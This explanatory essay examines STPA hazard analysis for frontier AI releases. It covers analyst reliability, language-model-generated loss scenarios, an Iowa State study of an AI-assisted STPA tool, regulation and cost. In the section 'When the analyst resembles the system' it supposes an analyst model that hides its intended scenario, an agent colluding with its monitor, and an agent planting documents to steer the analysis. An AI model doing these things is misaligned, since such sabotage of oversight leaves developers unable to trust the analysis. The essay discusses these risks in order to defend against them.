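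*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022) tested whether the same person gets the same results twice with STPA and two other systems methods, and how well those results match a reference analysis. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity. If people don't closely reproduce their own analyses, there is little reason to expect different people to agree more closely.

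Switching methods may not solve this. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues) compared CAST with two other accident analysis methods and found no meaningful difference in how consistently people reproduced their own analyses. No published study appears to have measured agreement between analysts applying STPA to a frontier AI developer.

Pooling several people's analyses may make the results more valid. Dallat and Salmon studied a related method, Net-HARMS, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. Individual participants did poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled their analyses. Experts also judged that some of the supposed false alarms might be credible risks.

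Pooling several analysts' findings catches more hazards, but not those that depend on facts missing from their documents. If each analyst independently finds 40% of the hazards, five together find 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Suppose instead that nobody can find a fifth of the hazards because the documents leave out the relevant facts, and each analyst independently finds half of the rest. Each still finds 40% on average, but five together find only 0.8 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 78%. Adding more analysts with the same documents can never raise the total above 80%. An interview with someone who knows the missing facts would help more than a sixth analyst.

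The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards are on neither. Suppose two analysts each find 20 real hazards, and ten are on both lists. The first analyst has found half of the second's hazards, so may have found about half of all hazards, which would make the total 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40. The combined list has 30, so about ten would be missing. The estimate is too low if both analysts tend to notice the same obvious hazards, but managers can still use it to see that the list is incomplete.

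### Hundreds of scenarios from a language model

A language model can supply a second list with little extra work. Mylius argues that STPA suits this use because it divides the analysis into small, defined tasks whose results people can trace and check. He also cites a 2025 review by Graydon and Lehman, which concluded that using language models to write safety arguments should count as experimental until research shows that it works. Mylius adds that reasoning models could soon make AI's contributions significantly more reliable.

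In an early study, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), two researchers who knew STPA well graded a model's answers word by word as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. They measured their agreement only after discussing the grades, which makes it look higher than it would if they had graded separately. They also left out any words that one of them had graded useful and the other incorrect. A safety team should worry about these cases most, because one of the two experts had accepted a plausible mistake.

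Carlucci and colleagues used language models more widely. They used a model to help read their source documents, suggest patterns for the FRAM analysis, and write about 250 loss scenarios for the STPA. That is nearly three scenarios for each combination of a UCA and one of Thomas's four classes. A person would find it hard to stay that thorough throughout. The researchers say they reviewed the model's work and that the scenarios were independently verified.

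They then had a second instance of the model sort the scenarios into general types, which made the results less specific. In the release case, "The reviewers report only once a week" would fall under "feedback missing or delayed". A manager who reads only the general type has to rediscover which report is late before knowing that the remedy is a daily report. The short list of types is a useful index as long as the company also keeps the 250 original scenarios.

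Carlucci and colleagues warn that the model's help can skew which scenarios an analyst considers, and they present the results as candidates rather than a complete list. Human reviewers are better at removing bad scenarios than at adding missing ones, because someone who reads 250 plausible scenarios has little reason to suspect that another is absent. Analysts could reduce this problem by listing a few scenarios themselves before they read the model's.

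### STPA of an STPA tool

A tool that writes hazard analyses can cause harm if engineers rely on its mistakes. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, published in July 2026, researchers at Iowa State University applied STPA to their own AI-assisted tool. One of them, Cody Fleming, had developed STECA.

In this tool, the model first proposes losses, hazards and a control structure. For every control action, ordinary software then creates an empty slot for each of the four types of unsafe control action (UCA), and the model must write a UCA in the slot or explain why none applies. This prevents the model from skipping a type without explanation. Eight automatic checks then look for faults such as vague wording, unverified standards and missing links.

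The researchers treated the model, the checks and the engineer on call as controllers. The analysis led to eight rules for running the tool.

| Hazardous situation | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Nobody can reconstruct what the tool asked the model | Log every request and answer |
| Two results come from different versions of the model | Record the version used in each run |
| Someone sends out a report with unresolved errors | Block the report unless an engineer gives a written reason |
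| A tampered description of the system steers the analysis | Treat the description as untrusted |

The other rules cover stored data, changes to the tool's instructions, and comparing results from several models. All eight are sensible, but most of them help people trace how an analysis went wrong and would not stop a tool from missing the main hazard.

A separate set of 21 principles covers how the model should write, for example by giving constraints that engineers can test and not inventing standards. To test the principles, the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad analyses and graded 300 answers from 0 to 2. The average score rose from 1.03 without instructions to 1.85 with the 21 principles, and the share of answers with full marks rose from 10% to 80%. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference, and adding the eight rules to the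 principles did not raise the score.

This is good evidence that specific instructions change what a model writes, but weaker evidence that they improve hazard analysis, because the requests tested for faults named in the principles, such as invented citations and skipped UCA types. The researchers also wrote the grading rules.

### How much depends on the model

The same study measures how much analyses differ when only the analyst changes. Four models analysed the tool from the same description, with the same instructions and settings.

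| Model | UCA slots | Control actions this implies | Of the eight rules, number that appeared in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 12 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 128 | 32 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 248 | 62 | 8 |

The tool creates four slots for each control action, so the differences between models come from the control structures they draw. Claude Sonnet 4 listed about five times as many control actions as GPT-4o. The slots guarantee that a model considers every action in its control structure, but an action it leaves out gets no slot. Human analysts have the same problem when they draw different control structures.

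More slots don't necessarily mean a better analysis, since some may repeat each other. Filled slots can also be misleading. In another test, one model's answers for eight slots were cut off, and the tool recorded those slots as "not applicable", with a note in the log. Labelling them "not analysed" would be safer, because an engineer who read only the grid could mistake a technical fault for a finding that no hazard exists.

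Whoever writes the description of the system also decides much of what the model can find. The researchers wrote descriptions of 66, 227 and 490 words with the same components, and a pair of models found four, three and eight of the rules respectively. The shortest description did not mention the part that compares several models' results, and the models did not find the rule about that part.

Repeating a run is another useful check. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same counts in three runs, while Claude Sonnet 4's counts varied by about 7%. But a model that produces the same list every time may miss the same hazards every time. An early, less controlled test suggested that all eight rules appeared only with the fullest set of instructions. When the researchers repeated it with fixed settings, the full set produced three rules and no instructions produced six. They published this failure to replicate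 the early result, and further runs suggested that much of the remaining difference was random.

The agreement score for two models' lists depends on the method used to decide whether two entries describe the same thing. The tool divides the number of words the entries share by the number of distinct words across the two, and accepts a match above 0.4. "Manager approves release late" and "Release approval by manager delayed" share two of six words, ignoring "by", so they score 0.33 and the tool treats them as different. For most parts of the analysis, a program that compares meanings raised the share of entries matched by 43 to 61 percentage points. A study of human analysts would also need to choose a matching method before reporting how well they agree.

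The researchers counted rules with a keyword search, and a language model used as a second judge often disagreed with it (Cohen's kappa was 0.39). Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two judges reach. For example, if two judges agree 70% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, their kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.4.

No safety engineers independently scored the analyses in the 2026 study, and the researchers consider such scoring the most important validation still to be done. In the 2023 study, experienced people graded a model's answers but did not write their own STPA for comparison. Neither study therefore shows how many hazards a model would miss that an expert would find. Most of the models in the 2026 study were also at least a year old when it appeared, so its exact counts are weak evidence about the best current models.

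### When the analyst resembles the system

In one hazard that Carlucci and colleagues list, the system under evaluation influences the criteria, monitoring tools or training data used to evaluate it. Their constraint requires the developer to keep these independent of the system. A developer would break this constraint if it asked a model to write the hazard analysis for that model's own release.

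This matters even if the model has no bad intentions. Suppose the new version in the release case fails to recognise that a question about a failed experiment can be dangerous. The same gap may lead it to answer such questions and to leave them out of the loss scenarios, so the safeguards team would have no such scenario to test.

Using a second instance of the model won't reveal the hazards that the model never thinks of. Suppose a system has 60 hazards, and the model never thinks of 20 of them. Two runs each find 20 of the other 40, with ten on both lists. The overlap formula gives a total of 40, which suggests that ten hazards are missing from the combined list of 30, but 30 are actually missing. Using a model from another company would make the estimate more reliable, although models trained on similar text may miss some of the same hazards. A person who has worked in the organisation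 would be better still.

An analyst model with goals of its own could leave the scenario it meant to use out of the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues' composite developer already recognises the risk that an agent will collude with a similar model that monitors it. An analyst model of the same type as the agent deserves the same suspicion. The agent could also influence the analysis by writing some of the internal documents that the analyst model reads, which is a good reason to treat those documents as untrusted.

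Resemblance can also help. In the Iowa State study, a pair of strong Claude models recovered all eight rules from a description of the tool. They did the same for a code-review assistant, even though its description did not mention audit logs, fixed model versions or planted instructions. Models may have learned a lot about the usual problems of AI tools. A developer could use them to find those problems and have people concentrate on authority, workload and pressure inside the company, which rarely appear in public text.

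Developers could test which flaws a model misses by having engineers write descriptions of invented systems, each with a planted flaw such as a warning that nobody receives, and count how many flaws the model finds. Invented systems are better for this than famous accidents, because the published explanation of a real accident may be in the model's training data.

### Adoption by developers, standards and law

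In September 2025, Mylius found that frontier developers' safety frameworks described no systematic way of identifying hazards. The companies have since revised some of those frameworks. Mylius used version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, for example, and Anthropic published version 3.0 in February 2026.

Carlucci and colleagues drew on the newer Anthropic policy and the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In June 2026 they wrote that current risk management for frontier AI had "little to say" about how people, tools and policies interact, and recommended that developers start using systems-level methods. This suggests that published practice had not changed much, but it does not settle the question, because they were looking for gaps in control and not checking each framework for a named hazard analysis method.

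A company may also use a method without publishing it. Google's engineers use STPA on software services, but that doesn't show that Google DeepMind uses it for model releases. Mylius recommends that every developer name its hazard analysis method in its safety framework. It would be useful for developers to also state who did the analysis and when they last updated it, since readers can tell little about the quality of the work from the method's name alone.

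The laws mainly cover what developers must assess and disclose. According to Carlucci and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risk, including loss of control. Developers must also report safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours when there is an imminent threat. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to evaluate and mitigate systemic risks. Carlucci and colleagues don't describe either as requiring STPA or a bow-tie, and they think neither defines loss of control precisely enough to guide consistent oversight.

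A developer could meet a duty to assess a risk with a careful STPA, an FMEA or a few hours of discussion. A regulator could narrow this range by requiring a documented, repeatable search for hazards and letting the developer choose the method. Requiring STPA by name would be harder to justify while the evidence on its reliability is so limited.

Other industries have gone further in standardising STPA. It appears in RTCA DO-356A, an aviation security document, and in ISO/PAS 21448, which covers road-vehicle hazards that arise without a fault. SAE International published a standard for STPA itself, J3307, in 2025. Such a standard can help buyers and regulators recognise an incomplete analysis, but two teams following it could still draw different control structures. Carlucci and colleagues report that general-purpose AI has no established risk-management standard of its own yet.

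AI developers are not unusual in this respect. *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics* describes an alleged gap between the systems methods researchers use and those practitioners use. The interviews at IBM suggest some reasons such a gap might persist. Nine of the 35 developers said practices and guidance for agent risks barely existed yet, and nine had put off work on risks because of time pressure.

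### Cost, expertise and paperwork

A common objection is that STPA takes too long for companies that release models every few months. In their experiment with students, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found fault trees the most efficient of the three methods. Mylius argues that a team can save time by drawing the whole control structure and then following up only the UCAs that lead to the most serious losses.

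This saves time, but it can remove an important finding. In the release case, a team that considered only deaths from pathogens would drop two of the seven UCAs, including UCA-5 (rolling back to a version that leaks conversations). It would then see no conflict with UCA-4 and would recommend a faster rollback, without learning that the manager may need a third command. A team should therefore at least list the UCAs for every loss before deciding which to study in detail.

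Language models reduce the work of writing scenarios but not the work of checking them. The Iowa State researchers spent only tens of dollars on model use for all their experiments. If a person needs half an hour to check each scenario, 250 scenarios take 125 hours, or about three working weeks. If the next release affects a fifth of them, checking those takes 25 hours. Mylius similarly argues that much of an STPA can be reused across products and threats. Reuse saves time only if somebody correctly identifies which scenarios the new release affects.

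He also cites evidence from software engineering that defects cost much more to repair late in development. For AI this varies. OpenAI could reduce GPT-4o's flattery within hours by changing the model's instructions, so a late repair was fairly easy, though users had already received bad advice. A company can't undo the theft of a model, because the thief keeps the copy. A developer with limited time should therefore start with the harms it can't reverse.

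Mylius points out that STPA courses and consultants are available. His estimate of a few weeks to learn STPA applies only to people who already work in system safety. A company without such people would need longer, and experience in aviation suggests that beginners also need a good facilitator. Hiring one facilitator to work with several product teams would probably be more effective than sending every engineer on a short course.

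The objection about paperwork is more serious, since a team can fill in hundreds of rows without changing the product. Mylius draws on the Nimrod Review, a British inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft in Afghanistan, to advise keeping an analysis focused on action. A simple test would be to count the decisions that an STPA changed. If a team has written 250 scenarios without changing a control or ordering a test, either it used its three weeks badly or the controls were already good. A second analyst could help managers find out which explanation is right.

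Mylius responds to the criticism that the analysis is subjective by pointing out that data on frontier AI risks are scarce, so expert judgement may be the best available method. This is a reasonable reply to people who want probabilities, but it doesn't address the finding that when people repeat an analysis, their results agree only weakly to moderately with their earlier ones. That would be a problem even if nobody wanted probabilities. Paying for two independent analyses would be a better response, though it would double part of the cost.

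He also suggests that developers share ready-made control structures and definitions, as carmakers share the AUTOSAR software framework. A first STPA would then take much less work. But if the shared diagram left out the sales director who pushes for an early release, every company that used it might overlook that pressure. Each company should therefore have its own staff correct the diagram before anyone fills in the grid.

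Implementing the recommended controls may cost more than the analysis. At IBM, 22 of the 35 developers said that controls raised their engineering costs, which continued after release because the controls needed maintenance. Twelve also described a trade-off between controls and the agent's performance. A developer that budgets three weeks for an STPA but nothing for carrying out its recommendations will probably identify hazards that its staff don't have time to remove.
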